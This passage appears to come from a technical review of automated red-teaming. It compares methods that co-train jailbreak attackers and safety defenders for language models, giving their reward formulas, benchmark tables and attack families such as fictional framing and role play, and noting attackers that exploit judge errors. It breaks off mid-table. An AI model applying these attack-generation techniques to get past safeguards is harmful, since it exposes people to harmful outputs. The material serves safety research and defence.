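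AdvGame is deliberately not zero-sum. It rewards the attacker when the defender helps with a harmful request or refuses a harmless one, so the attacker has to make each kind of request look like the other. If the attacker were rewarded for any bad answer, it could win by making the defender produce gibberish, which is neither a helpful reply nor a proper refusal.

Both models learn by direct preference optimization. For a preferred text w and a rejected text l, the loss is

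−log σ(β log [(π(w)/π₀(w)) / (π(l)/π₀(l))]),

where π is the probability under the current model, π₀ is the probability under the starting model, σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β is 0.1. At the start the ratio in square brackets is 1 and the loss is 0.69. If training doubles the probability of w and halves that of l, the ratio is 4 and the loss falls to 0.63.

AdvGame generates its training texts with a running average of each model's recent weights, which made training more stable.

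### Alternating updates and separate rewards

Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Attack and Defend*, also use two models, which take turns learning for ten steps each. Their method, AdvGRPO, runs the same harmful goal several times and compares each result with the others. If one run earns reward r, its advantage is

(r − average reward in the group) / standard deviation in the group,

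and training makes texts with a positive advantage more likely.

AdvGRPO gives the attacker two rewards. One measures how fully the defender's answer meets the harmful goal, and the other measures whether the attack stays on topic and reads well. AdvGRPO normalizes each reward before combining them, and gives harm twice the weight of writing quality. Without normalization, the reward that varied more within a group of attacks would dominate the sum. For example, if the eight attacks in a group differed by about 0.3 in writing quality but only 0.05 in harm, the attacker would learn mostly to write well.

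AdvGRPO trains its defender on batches that are half attacks and half harmless requests. The harmless requests are written plainly, whereas Self-RedTeam and AdvGame also have the attacker disguise some of them. An AdvGRPO defender might therefore learn to treat anything that looks like a jailbreak as harmful.

### Comparing the scores

All three methods have results for the same defender, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with about seven billion weights. The first four columns of figures in the table below give the percentage of harmful test prompts that drew a harmful answer, and the last two give the percentage of harmless requests that the defender answered. AdvGRPO's defenders trained against attackers with either 7 or 14 billion weights.

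| Source of scores and defender | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN | WildGuardTest | Harmless, WildJailbreak | Harmless, XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvGame paper, original model | 31.6 | 69.6 | 36.3 | 38.6 | 100.0 | 82.4 |
| AdvGame paper, Self-RedTeam | 16.8 | 41.1 | 36.3 | 22.0 | 98.4 | 82.8 |
| AdvGame paper, AdvGame | 4.7 | 8.5 | 10.3 | 1.2 | 94.4 | 81.2 |
| AdvGRPO paper, original model | 18.8 | 85.9 | 39.3 | 23.7 | 99.2 | 95.6 |
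| AdvGRPO paper, 7B attacker | 8.1 | 31.7 | 25.7 | 2.0 | 95.6 | 95.6 |
| AdvGRPO paper, 14B attacker | 4.7 | 21.2 | 24.0 | 1.7 | 88.8 | 93.6 |

Bullwinkel and colleagues compared their own scores directly with Self-RedTeam and AdvGame scores copied from the AdvGame paper. But the two papers report very different scores for the same original model, so they must be measuring differently. On XSTest, for example, nearly all of the reported advantage of AdvGRPO's defenders over AdvGame's in the share of questions answered is already present in the two papers' scores for the original model. Relative to the original model's score in each paper, AdvGame lost 1.2 percentage points on XSTest, while AdvGRPO lost nothing with the smaller attacker and 2.0 points with the larger one.

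AdvGame still looks like the strongest of the three on safety. It cut attack success by 88 percent on WildJailbreak and 72 percent on DAN, compared with 75 and 39 percent for the better AdvGRPO defender. AdvGame has somewhat of an advantage on WildJailbreak because its seed requests come from that dataset, while AdvGRPO takes its harmful goals from AdvBench.

The models lost little general ability. No method changed the score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, by more than about 0.2 points. The exception was ARC-Challenge, a science test, where Paulus and colleagues found that Self-RedTeam's score dropped from 90 to 80 percent. Liu and colleagues found no drop on the same test using their own testing software.

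Over-refusal is a bigger problem on some models. When Paulus and colleagues applied AdvGame to Llama 3.1 8B, the share of WildJailbreak's harmless requests that it answered, which are written like jailbreaks, fell from 98.8 to 69.9 percent, although its XSTest score rose. They attribute the drop to the Llama attacker, which they think was too limited to produce enough hard examples of this kind. If they are right, an attacker can leave gaps in the harmless training examples as well as the harmful ones.

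### Why weak attacks teach the defender nothing

Suppose AdvGRPO runs eight attacks on one goal and the defender refuses all of them. Every attack scores 0 for harm, so the standard deviation is zero and the method sets all the advantages to zero. The attacker learns nothing, and neither does the defender, because all eight of its answers were equally safe. If one attack scores 0.8 and the rest score 0, the successful attack gets an advantage of about 2.6 and the others about −0.4, so both sides can learn.

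If each attack either succeeds, with probability p, or fails, the chance that a group of eight contains both outcomes is 1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸. This is 8 percent at p = 0.01, 57 percent at p = 0.1 and 99 percent at p = 0.5. Learnability sampling favours levels that are solved about half the time for much the same reason. AdvGRPO's graded scores reduce this effect, because a partly harmful answer still scores differently from a refusal.

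Bullwinkel and colleagues found that when both models start untrained, the defender soon dominates, because resisting weak attacks is easier than inventing strong ones. They therefore train the attacker alone before co-training begins. To measure the effect of this step and two other parts of the method, they removed them one at a time and trained three defenders per version. The table gives average attack success rates, with standard deviations across runs.

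| Version | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN | WildGuardTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 4.9 ± 1.2 | 21.8 ± 5.4 | 22.9 ± 5.8 | 1.9 ± 0.6 |
| Untrained attacker at the start | 7.1 ± 1.5 | 32.1 ± 16.9 | 29.4 ± 6.0 | 3.1 ± 2.2 |
| Rewards added before normalizing | 5.9 ± 5.0 | 30.4 ± 14.9 | 27.3 ± 4.3 | 2.1 ± 1.4 |
| Switching sides at every step | 6.0 ± 1.8 | 22.9 ± 6.6 | 28.2 ± 5.9 | 1.9 ± 0.5 |

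Starting with an untrained attacker gave the worst average on all four tests, but with only three runs per version, the evidence is weaker than it looks from the averages. The 10-point gap on WildJailbreak is only about as large as its standard error, because some of these runs went badly and others did not. The HarmBench gap is smaller but more reliable, at about twice its standard error.

Training against the larger attacker also produced a safer defender, which Bullwinkel and colleagues take as further evidence that strong attackers help. But they trained with each attacker size only once. The defender trained against the larger attacker also refused 11 percent of WildJailbreak's harmless requests, compared with 4 percent for the other defender, so some of its added safety may come only from refusing more requests in general.

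AdvGame got the best scores without giving its attacker a head start, possibly because of its pairwise judge. Even if the defender refuses both versions of a request, the judge must pick a winner, so the attacker still gets an update. That update may be close to random when the two answers are nearly the same.

### Successful attacks that taught little

An attacker that constantly succeeds can still supply poor training data. *Secure Tug-of-War (SecTOW)* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trains a defender model that reads images as well as text. In each of three rounds, an attacker learns to break the current defender and then writes a large batch of new attacks. The method keeps the attacks that work in at least half of repeated attempts and trains the defender on these and an equal number of harmless examples.

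The attacker gets the same reward for every successful attack, whether or not it resembles earlier ones. Dai and colleagues therefore stopped its training when the average difference between its attacks fell by 10 percent. To test the rule's effect, they removed it and measured attack success on two sets of image-and-text attacks.

| Defender | JailBreakV-28k | MM-SafetyBench |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 19.2% | 67.3% |
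| After brief supervised training, before the attacks | 12.0% | 42.8% |
| After three rounds without the diversity rule | 9.1% | 37.4% |
| After one round with the rule | 2.6% | 5.2% |
| After three rounds with the rule | 0.6% | 3.0% |

Without the rule, the attacker earned high rewards from repetitive attacks. After three rounds of training on these attacks, the defender was barely better than the supervised model it started from, and it had improved much less than it did in a single round with the rule. It also refused 10 percent of harmless questions on a general test, compared with 0.8 percent under the full method. The rule ends training early as well as keeping attacks varied, so overtraining may account for part of the damage. Still, the attacker's high rewards here did not mean that its attacks were good training data.

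Dai and colleagues also train the attacker against an undefended model first. When they removed both this stage and the defender's initial supervised training, keeping the number of training steps the same, attack success rose to 9.3 and 42.0 percent. This fits the view that weak attacks provide little training signal, but because both stages were removed together, the result does not isolate the effect of the attacker's initial training.

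### How much the attacker's learning adds

None of these scores alone shows that the attacker has to learn, because a defender might do just as well with requests that a fixed model rewrites, or with no rewriting at all. In the most useful control, Paulus and colleagues trained the defender on requests from an attacker that could learn the required output format but not how to attack better. This is close to random sampling, because the frozen attacker keeps writing new requests but never adapts to the defender.

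| Qwen defender | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 31.6 | 69.6 | 36.3 |
| Frozen attacker | 5.1 | 16.6 | 15.0 |
| Learning attacker | 4.7 | 8.5 | 10.3 |
| Learning attacker, judge scores one answer at a time | 14.1 | 30.8 | 20.7 |
| Learning attacker, no weight averaging | 19.9 | 49.5 | 25.0 |

The frozen attacker alone produced 99 percent of the improvement on HarmBench, 87 percent on WildJailbreak and 82 percent on DAN. Letting the attacker learn then halved the remaining failures on WildJailbreak and removed about a third of those on DAN. This would be a real benefit, but the paper gives no error ranges for these scores. If AdvGame's results vary between runs as much as AdvGRPO's do, the HarmBench and DAN differences could easily be chance. The comparison also leaves out over-refusal. The judge's method of comparing answers and the averaging of weights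 each made more difference than letting the attacker learn.

Liu and colleagues use a different control, with the same reinforcement learning algorithm but no attacker. They describe it as training on static attacks, but their account of the data suggests that the defender receives only plain requests. Comparison with this control therefore measures the benefit of rewriting requests, but cannot separate the effect of learned rewriting from that of fixed rewriting. The table gives attack success rates, in percent, for the two approaches on four models, each with extra supervised training to preserve conversational ability.

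| Model | WildJailbreak: original | Plain requests | Self-RedTeam | DAN: original | Plain requests | Self-RedTeam |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 86.6 | 65.5 | 53.9 | 51.7 | 32.8 | 33.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 86.4 | 56.6 | 48.9 | 39.0 | 21.4 | 22.2 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 74.2 | 50.5 | 37.2 | 21.7 | 10.4 | 10.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.5 | 25.9 | 21.4 | 54.0 | 23.0 | 23.9 |

Training against the attacker helped on WildJailbreak every time. With the extra supervised training, it never helped on DAN, where defenders trained on plain requests did very slightly better. Without that extra training, Self-RedTeam beat plain requests on DAN for all three Qwen models (12.2 versus 4.0 percent on the largest), but those models had lost much of their ability to follow instructions well. On Llama, the attacker made the DAN result worse.

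The other two methods have no control of this kind. AdvGRPO's experiments vary the attacker's starting strength and size, but the attacker always learns. SecTOW compares its defender with one given supervised training on a fixed set of jailbreaks, which reached the same 0.6 percent on JailBreakV-28k and 14 percent on MM-SafetyBench but refused 21 percent of harmless questions. SecTOW's advantage could come from its attacker, its use of reinforcement learning, or its stopping rules. A fairer test would apply the same algorithm and rules to the fixed jailbreaks.

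### Attacks unlike those in training

The difference between the WildJailbreak and DAN results probably reflects where the tests come from. Self-RedTeam and AdvGame both take their seeds from WildJailbreak's plain requests, and the WildJailbreak test uses disguised requests from the same dataset. DAN's jailbreaks are instructions to play a character with no restrictions, a style that a learned attacker may never produce. HarmBench's set is broader, with 1,500 attacks that 15 methods produced for other models, but none adapts to the defender under test.

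AdvGame shows the same pattern on Llama 3.1 8B, where attack success fell from 58.6 to 6.4 percent on WildJailbreak but only from 49.3 to 42.0 percent on DAN. Paulus and colleagues also tested circuit breakers, a defence that changes how a model internally represents harmful content and needs no learned attacker. On a slightly older version of Llama, it held the success rate of DAN attacks to 1 percent and did about as well as AdvGame on HarmBench, though it refused more harmless requests. This suggests that DAN isn't an especially hard test in general. Bullwinkel and colleagues suspect that AdvGRPO's attacker had narrowed to too few kinds of attack to prepare the defender for DAN.

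Running an outside attack method on the finished defender is a harder test, because the method can respond to what the defender does. Paulus and colleagues used two methods that repeatedly reword a request in readable text, and a third that uses the defender's internal calculations to build unreadable strings. For the Qwen defender, AdvGame cut the success rates of the two readable attacks from 45 and 49 percent of harmful goals to 7 and 10 percent. It cut the success rate of the unreadable attack from 62 to 25 percent, slightly worse than Self-RedTeam's 23 percent. AdvGame's training penalizes the attacker for straying far from ordinary text, so its defender was trained on few such strings.

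Liu and colleagues found that two outside single-message attacks succeeded less often against all three Qwen models after training. A third attack, which spreads a harmful request over several innocent-looking messages, succeeded against the 7B model on 88 percent of 50 harmful goals before training and 80 percent after. They did not run these attacks on the defenders trained on plain requests, so the results do not show how much the learned attacker contributed to the improvement.

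Self-RedTeam's defender had trained only on opening messages, which may explain why it did poorly in longer conversations. Bullwinkel and colleagues' 14B attacker succeeded on 80 percent of HarmBench goals against OpenAI's GPT-4.1 with one message. A version trained for longer conversations succeeded on 91 percent with up to five messages. But the AdvGRPO defenders they tested had all trained against single-message attacks.

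## Measurements of how attackers narrow during training

If AdvGRPO's attacker narrowed to a few kinds of attack, as Bullwinkel and colleagues suspect, its defender had little chance to practise against the rest. Checking this requires a measure of variety. Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, uses attack diversity retention, which compares a trained attacker's output with that of the same attacker before training. (Red teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses.)

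The attacker writes eight attacks on each of 26 harmful goals. A text encoder, a neural network that turns a text into a list of numbers, places texts with similar meanings close together. If θ is the angle between two of these lists, treated as arrows, the distance between the texts is 1 − cos θ. This is 0 when the arrows point the same way and 1 when they are at right angles. Eight attacks form 28 pairs, and d_g(u) is the average distance over the pairs for goal g after u attacker updates. Then

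retention after u updates = Σ d_g(u) / Σ d_g(0),

where both sums run over the same goals. In one run, the average distance fell from 0.228 to 0.137, so retention was 0.60.

Retention counts failed attacks as well as successful ones. An untrained attacker rarely succeeds, so much of its variety is in failed attacks, and losing that variety may do the defender little harm. Retention also compares only attacks on the same goal, so it does not measure whether the attacker uses the same few tricks for every goal.

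### Three co-training runs

Tava trained an attacker with 14 billion weights alongside a defender, the small open model Phi-4-mini. The attacker was trained much as in AdvGRPO, with 16 attacks on each goal, but its reward was 1 for a successful attack and 0 for a failure, with no credit for writing quality. After every two attacker updates, the defender trained on up to 64 successful attacks and 32 harmless requests. Tava decided in advance to count an attacker as narrowed if the whole 95 percent confidence interval for retention was below 0.75 and its attacks still worked.

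All three runs met this criterion at the final check, after 24 attacker updates, but not at either of two earlier checks.

| Measurement | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retention at the final check | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| Retention among attacks of similar length | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| Goals achieved on the first attempt, before training | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| Goals achieved on the first attempt, at the final check | 85% | 58% | 77% |
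| Hypothetical framing, share of successes at the last update | 79% | 63% | 32% |

Variety rose at first in two of the runs. Retention reached 1.41 after one update in run 1 and 1.66 after two updates in run 2, so researchers running a short experiment could have concluded that training makes attackers more varied.

The table shows success rates against the untrained defender. The attackers' median success rate against the defender that was learning from their attacks also rose, from 4 percent in the first three updates to 40 percent in the last three. The defender was therefore still failing against an increasingly narrow set of attacks.

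Tava used automatic labels to sort the successful attacks into seven families. Hypothetical framing, which presents a request as fiction or a thought experiment, accounted for 14 percent of successes in the first three updates and 63 percent in the last three. It accounted for none of the untrained attacker's successes, but there were only 20 of those, so the 14 percent, which is based on 541 successes, is a more reliable baseline.

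The attacker succeeded so much more often in the later period that successes in the other six families together rose from about 460 to about 2,070, even though their combined share fell. But the defender trains on at most 64 successes per round, so the mix of its training data depends on the shares. If those 64 reflect the attacker's late output, about 40 use hypothetical framing, one or two use role play, and a request in disguised wording appears less than once in ten rounds.

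Attack length explains part of the fall in retention. The attacks grew longer during training, and the encoder tends to place long attacks closer together even before training. Comparing only attacks of similar length raised final retention by 0.07 to 0.09, and every confidence interval then extended above 0.75. Tava stopped training after seeing that retention had fallen below the threshold, so the final intervals understate the uncertainty.

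### With and without a learning defender

To find the cause, Tava (2026), in *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, trained three more attackers from the same random seed. The first faced a learning defender, as before, and the second faced a frozen one. The third faced a learning defender but trained at half the learning rate, so each update changed the attacker less. Each iteration in the table is one attacker update, and success is the share of all attacks that worked against the untrained defender.

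| Attacker | Retention, iteration 12 | Retention, iteration 24 | Success, iteration 12 | Success, iteration 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-trained | 0.891 | 0.552 | 50% | 84% |
| Frozen defender | 0.496 | 0.519 | 61% | 67% |
| Half learning rate | 0.995 | 0.705 | 16% | 53% |

The attacker facing the frozen defender narrowed earliest, but the co-trained attacker was nearly as narrow by iteration 24. A learning defender may therefore delay narrowing without preventing it. The reason for the delay is unclear. The defender may learn to refuse the attacker's most frequent attacks, removing their advantage, but attacks resembling earlier successes did about as well just after a defender update as at other times.

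At a given level of success, halving the learning rate did not preserve more variety than ordinary co-training. At iterations where 40 to 50 percent of attacks succeeded, average retention was 0.93 for the co-trained attacker, 0.75 for the half-rate attacker and 0.68 for the attacker facing a frozen defender. Halving the rate looks like the best protection when success is not taken into account, but the half-rate attacker had also learned much less.

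Each condition was run only once, so some of these differences may be due to chance. The co-trained and frozen-defender runs had identical settings until the first defender update, yet their retention already differed by 0.16 at that point. But the frozen-defender run's retention of 0.496 at iteration 12 is far below the 0.70 to 0.89 of the four runs with a learning defender and the full learning rate.

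### Why the success-only reward is the main suspect

Tava examined six possible causes: the defender's adaptation, differences in how often attacks succeed, the reward, the selection of attacks for training, unusually large updates, and the measure itself.

The attacker narrowed even against a frozen defender, so narrowing does not require the defender to adapt. The selection of attacks for each update does not seem to cause it either. Each update used a random selection of at most 512 of the roughly 1,200 to 1,500 available attacks, and this selection was about as varied as the full set. Large updates cannot be the main cause, because the half-rate attacker lost 30 percent of its variety even though all its updates were small. They may speed up narrowing, since the frozen-defender run had by far the largest early update and narrowed first. Adjusting for attack length raised final retention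 by 0.05 to 0.14, but all three attackers still ended below their starting variety.

The other two causes could work together. Some attacks succeed more often than others even when the defender never changes. Tava matched each new attack to the most similar attack on the same goal from the previous iteration. New attacks whose match had succeeded had a success rate 10 to 15 percentage points higher than the rest. From the first iteration onward, the average distance between successful attacks was also 7 to 30 percent smaller than between attacks in general. A random sample of attacks would show almost no such difference.

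The reward then reinforces whatever succeeds. If 4 of the 16 attacks on a goal succeed, AdvGRPO's formula gives each success an advantage of about 1.7 and each failure about −0.6. Even if three of the successes use nearly the same story and the fourth uses a new approach, all four get 1.7, with no bonus for novelty.

Small differences in success can compound quickly. In the co-trained attacker's last six iterations, attacks with its most common four-word opening succeeded 62 percent of the time, compared with 52 percent for the others. If an attacker simply copied its successes, each update would multiply the odds of the better style by 62/52, and an even split would become about 68 to 1 after 24 updates. Real training is less simple, but one opening still came to dominate. The most common opening appeared in 7 to 16 percent of attacks in iterations 7 to 11 and 83 to 88 percent in iterations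 21 to 24.

This evidence is indirect, because Tava never changed the reward or measured whether an update made particular successful attacks more likely. In the three earlier runs, how overrepresented a family was among successes barely predicted whether its share would grow in the next update, with correlations of 0.15, 0.09 and −0.01. All the results also depend on one judge and one text encoder. If the judge too often labels fiction as harmful, the attacker may have learned to exploit that bias as well as the defender's weaknesses.

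### Keeping the choice of words random

Bullwinkel and colleagues tried to prevent narrowing by keeping the attacker's choice of tokens random. They measured this randomness with entropy, −Σ p log p, where p is the probability of each possible next token. Entropy is higher when the probability is spread more evenly across tokens.

Whenever average entropy fell below a limit, one remedy gave the attacker a bonus for entropy in its first five tokens, where an attack's approach takes shape. The other, on-policy entropy-flow optimization (OPEFO), rescaled each update so that changes raising entropy balanced changes lowering it. The researchers trained three attackers against GPT-4.1, one with each remedy and one with neither.

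| Measurement after 200 steps | No remedy | Entropy bonus | OPEFO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average token entropy | 1.02 | 1.60 | 1.17 |
| Word overlap between attacks (lower is more varied) | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| Average distance between attacks on one goal | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.30 |
| Attack success rate | 83.9% | 73.4% | 83.8% |

The bonus made the attacks somewhat more varied but less successful, and a slightly larger bonus made the attacker's text incoherent. OPEFO changed little. The researchers read the attacks and found that the untreated and OPEFO attackers almost always framed requests as thrillers or crime novels. With the bonus, the attacker also invented documentaries and training courses, but every attack still put the harmful request inside a harmless fictional or professional scenario.

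Token entropy is a poor measure of how varied an attacker's strategies are. An attacker that picks evenly among ten synonyms but then always tells the same story has an entropy of 2.3 at that word, while one that picks evenly between two words leading to completely different strategies has an entropy of only 0.7. Bullwinkel and colleagues therefore suggest rewarding new strategies directly, giving the attacker several sets of instructions, or training against a pool of different defenders. They stop their own co-training once the attack reward levels off, because further training could overfit the defender to the attacker's few approaches.

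### Rewards for novelty

Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models*, reward an attacker for writing attacks unlike any it has written before. For an attack x, the attacker maximizes the average of

R − βK − λ log π(x) + λ₁B₁(x) + λ₂B₂(x).

Here R is the judge's score for the defender's answer, and K measures how far the attacker has moved from ordinary text. π(x) is the probability that the attacker writes x, so the third term rewards randomness. B₁ penalizes word overlap with all earlier attacks, and B₂ penalizes similarity in meaning to them, as measured by a text encoder. The λs and β are weights set by the designer. Repeating an attack brings a smaller reward each time because each copy joins the history of earlier attacks.

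Against small models with little safety training, the novelty reward produced more varied attacks with an equal or higher success rate. Making the attacker's word choice more random did not produce as much variety. These findings agree with Bullwinkel and colleagues' results, although the experiments used much weaker models.

The judge still made mistakes. The method found 196 prompts that made Llama 2, an open model with safety training, give answers the judge rated as toxic. But the four examples printed in the paper are harmless questions, including one about playing college football, and the model responded with confused refusals. Attackers rewarded for novelty can therefore find a variety of judge errors as well as, or instead of, a variety of defender failures.

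*DiveR-CT* (2024), which presents another attack method for language models, reports that novelty rewards based on past attacks can make attacks more varied at first but lose their effect as training continues. Measurements taken early in training may therefore overstate the benefit.

In Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024), *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, the attacker instead writes a series of attacks on the same goal and can see its previous attempts. For each attempt after the first, the reward is

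success × difference from past attempts × a penalty for excess length.

Because the scores are multiplied, the attacker cannot get a high reward from success alone. Ignoring length, an attack that scores 0.9 for success and 0.1 for difference gets a reward of 0.09, while one that scores 0.6 for both gets 0.36. Without the length penalty, the attacker could make its attacks look more varied by adding irrelevant text.

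An attack's difference score is 1 minus its similarity to the closest earlier attempt in the series. To focus on style, Beutel and colleagues remove the part of each attack's encoding that reflects its goal, so two attacks that use the same story template for different crimes count as similar.

The study trained attackers against GPT-4 Turbo and compared several rewards, including one based on Hong and colleagues' method. The table shows averages over three training runs for each learned method. Higher variety scores mean larger distances between attacks.

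| Method | Overall variety | Style variety | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted attacker, no training | 0.24 | 0.67 | 1% |
| Success reward only | 0.02 | 0.05 | 96% |
| Novelty compared with earlier batches | 0.08 | 0.21 | 69% |
| Rewards tied to specific goals and examples | 0.11 | 0.31 | 89% |
| The same, plus difference from past attempts | 0.15 | 0.38 | 86% |
| The same, with difference measured by style | 0.14 | 0.48 | 79% |

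This supports Tava's explanation more directly than Tava's own experiments do, because the researchers changed the reward and variety changed with it. The attacker rewarded only for success had almost no variety, while one also rewarded for differences in style kept about 70 percent of the untrained attacker's style variety and still usually succeeded. But success rates varied a lot between runs, especially with the novelty reward, where the standard deviation was 42 percentage points.

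The novelty method's attacks scored as fairly varied but looked "fairly uniform to the human eye". The attackers also tended to ignore their assigned goals and elicit whatever harmful content was easiest. Those rewarded for differing from past attempts achieved their specific goal only 3 percent of the time, so they varied in style but had little control over the subject.

### Filling an archive of different attacks

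An archive of attacks can preserve variety without a novelty reward. *Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) uses an archive laid out as a grid of ten kinds of harm by ten attack styles. Each of the 100 cells stores the best attack found so far for that combination.

At each step, the method picks a stored attack and a target cell, and a language model rewrites the attack to fit that cell. The defender answers, and a judge compares its answer with the one it gave to the cell's current attack. The cell keeps whichever attack produced the more harmful answer. Because attacks are compared only within a cell, a strong fiction-based attack cannot displace a weaker role-play attack, but it can still be rewritten to fit other cells. Starting every attack from scratch, or rewriting attacks only within their own cells, lowered success rates.

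After 2,000 steps, about 92 percent of the attacks in the archive worked against Llama 2 and Llama 3. Filling every cell of the grid does not guarantee variety, because one attack can fit several categories. Samvelyan and colleagues therefore discard rewritten attacks that are too similar to the original. When they removed this filter, the success rate rose from 92 to 99 percent, but a measure of word overlap rose from 0.42 to 0.79 as the method reused its best attacks in many cells. The designer's categories also limit the search, since a style of attack missing from the list has no cell of its own.

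### Sampling in proportion to reward

Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an attacker toward the attack with the highest reward. A generative flow network instead learns to produce each attack x with probability R(x)/Z, where R(x) is its reward and Z is the total reward of all possible attacks. Earlier, copying successes led to odds of 68 to 1 in favor of producing an attack with a 62 percent success rate over one with a 52 percent rate. If those rates were the rewards of the only two possible attacks, a flow network would produce them 54 and 46 percent of the time.

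Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Learning diverse attacks on large language models for robust red-teaming*, define the reward as

R(x) = exp(t/β) × p₀(x)^(1/γ),

where t is the average logarithm of the judge's probability that the answer is toxic, and p₀(x) is how likely an ordinary language model is to write x. The settings β and γ control how strongly each part counts. Their training minimizes

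(log [Z × p(x)/R(x)])²,

where p(x) is the attacker's current probability of writing x. This loss is zero when p(x) equals R(x)/Z, as intended.

With β = 0.1, the method in effect raises toxicity scores to the tenth power. If the judge scored two equally natural attacks 0.62 and 0.52, the attacker would be trained to generate them in a ratio of 85 to 15, rather than the 54 to 46 given by the raw scores. A larger β preserves variety but produces more attacks that fail. Lee and colleagues therefore add a second stage, in which they restart the attacker and train it to imitate all the sufficiently harmful and natural attacks from the first stage, weighted equally.

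On Gemma 2B, a small open model, the flow network alone succeeded 12 percent of the time, compared with 85 percent after the second stage. An attacker trained only for success reached 98 percent by repeating almost the same attack, but that attack failed completely on nine of ten other models. The two-stage attacker's prompts worked on all ten, at rates from 23 to 77 percent. Hong and colleagues' novelty method found no working attacks on Gemma in this experiment.

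*Stable-GFlowNet* (Kwon, Baek and colleagues, 2026) reports that flow networks are also prone to unstable training and loss of variety, which noisy rewards make worse. Its method avoids estimating Z by comparing pairs of attacks. If the attacker samples correctly, p(x)/R(x) is the same for every attack, so Z cancels out. The method also reduces the influence of noisy rewards and discourages gibberish. The paper reports more varied and more successful attacks across several settings.

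Sampling in proportion to reward would help in the earlier example with 10,000 starting states. If every failure had a reward of 1 and every other state had a reward of 0, an attacker that had already discovered region B would draw the single state there about 1 percent of the time, a hundred times more often than with uniform sampling. The other 99 percent of draws would go to region A, because the method gives each failure equal weight, whichever region it is in. For the same reason, a language-model weakness that thousands of phrasings expose is sampled far more often than one that only a few expose.

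### Coverage bonuses in control tasks

In a simulator, an attacker's reward can depend directly on the states the attacker reaches, without a text encoder. *Toward Evaluating Robustness of Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Policy* (2023) introduces IMAP (Intrinsically Motivated Adversarial Policy), which adds an exploration bonus to the attacker's reward. IMAP has four versions of this bonus, two of which concern coverage.

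The state-coverage bonus rewards the attacker for spreading its visits evenly over the states. The policy-coverage bonus rewards it for moving away from regions it has already explored. Suppose a playing field has ten zones and earlier versions of the attacker explored five of them. The state-coverage bonus favours an attacker that divides its time among all ten zones, while the policy-coverage bonus favours one that goes to the other five. The policy-coverage bonus therefore depends on the history of training, much like the novelty rewards for language models.

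IMAP's attackers beat several defenders that had trained against attackers or with other protections against disturbance. With the policy-coverage bonus, one attacker learned to block its opponent. Better exploration exposed weaknesses that the defenders' original training or testing had missed, which suggests that the search error ε was substantial there. But an attacker can also earn its exploration bonus in states where the defender never fails.

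### Different wording and different failures

The same attacker can look narrower, unchanged or more varied depending on the measure of variety. In Tava's second study, the average encoder distance between the co-trained attacker's attacks on the same goal fell by nearly half, but a measure based on shared three-word phrases hardly changed, because even similar attacks seldom contain the same phrases. In one of the earlier runs, the mix of attack families became more even while attacks within each family grew more alike.

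None of these measures counts failure regions, which group attacks by why the defender fails. A hundred differently worded stories belong to one region if they all work because the defender treats fiction as harmless. Two attacks with similar wording may work for different reasons. An attacker can therefore increase its measured variety without finding a new region, or reduce it by dropping attacks that never worked.

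One way to look for separate failure regions is to repair the defender against some attacks and see which others still work. If repairing it against one story-based attack also stops ninety others, they probably share a cause, while a role-play attack that still works probably exploits a different weakness. The test is imperfect because training can have side effects, such as making the defender refuse more requests in general, but it is closer to the definition of a failure region than measuring the distance between texts is.

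### Whether more varied attacks produce better defenders

Hong and colleagues and Beutel and colleagues measured the attacks but did not train defenders on them. Samvelyan and colleagues trained Llama 2 to refuse 1,200 attacks from 12 of their archives. On 300 attacks from three other archives, the success rate fell from 92 to 0.3 percent. But when they ran the whole attack search again on the retrained model, it produced a new archive of attacks with a 39 percent success rate. The old archives had missed many weaknesses, despite their variety. The experiment also included no defender trained on an equal number of less varied attacks, so it does not show how much variety contributed to the improvement.

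Lee and colleagues come closer to such a comparison. They trained copies of Gemma 2B to refuse 1,024 attacks from each of six methods, then tested every copy against the attacks from all six. The copy trained on the two-stage flow network's attacks was the most robust to attacks from the other reinforcement learning methods, and the other copies could not resist the flow network's attacks. Neither nearly identical successful attacks nor varied attacks that mostly failed were enough to produce this robustness. The result is consistent with defenders needing attacks that are both varied and effective, but it does not isolate the effect of variety, because each copy had an advantage against the method that supplied its training data and the methods differed in strength as well as variety.

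The strongest hint that varied attacks improve defenders is still the benefit of SecTOW's diversity rule, although that rule also shortened the attacker's training. Bullwinkel and colleagues did not test whether a more varied attacker would improve their defender's poor results on DAN. A cleaner experiment would train two defenders on the same number of equally successful attacks, with one set much more varied than the other, and then train new attackers against both.

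## Attackers checked against independent estimates of failure

In a simulator, researchers can sometimes estimate how many failures an attacker missed, which measures of variety can't show. They build an approximate list of all the failures by running the defender through millions of randomly drawn episodes, or by working through every state if there are few enough, and compare it with the failures the attacker found.

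### Weighting the attacker's episodes

An attacker chooses dangerous episodes on purpose, so its raw failure rate says little about how often the defender would fail in normal use. Importance weighting corrects for this. If p(x) is the natural probability of episode x and q(x) is its probability under the attacker, the episode gets a weight of p(x)/q(x). Over n episodes,

estimated failure rate = (1/n) Σ [p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)] c(xᵢ),

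where c is 1 if the defender fails and 0 otherwise.

Suppose a self-driving car meets three kinds of episode, and an attacker runs 1,000 of them.

| Episode | Natural share | Crash rate | Attacker's share | Weight | Crashes | Added to the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary traffic | 98.9% | 0% | 0% | – | 0 | 0% |
| Another car cuts in | 1% | 2% | 90% | 1/90 | 18 | 0.02% |
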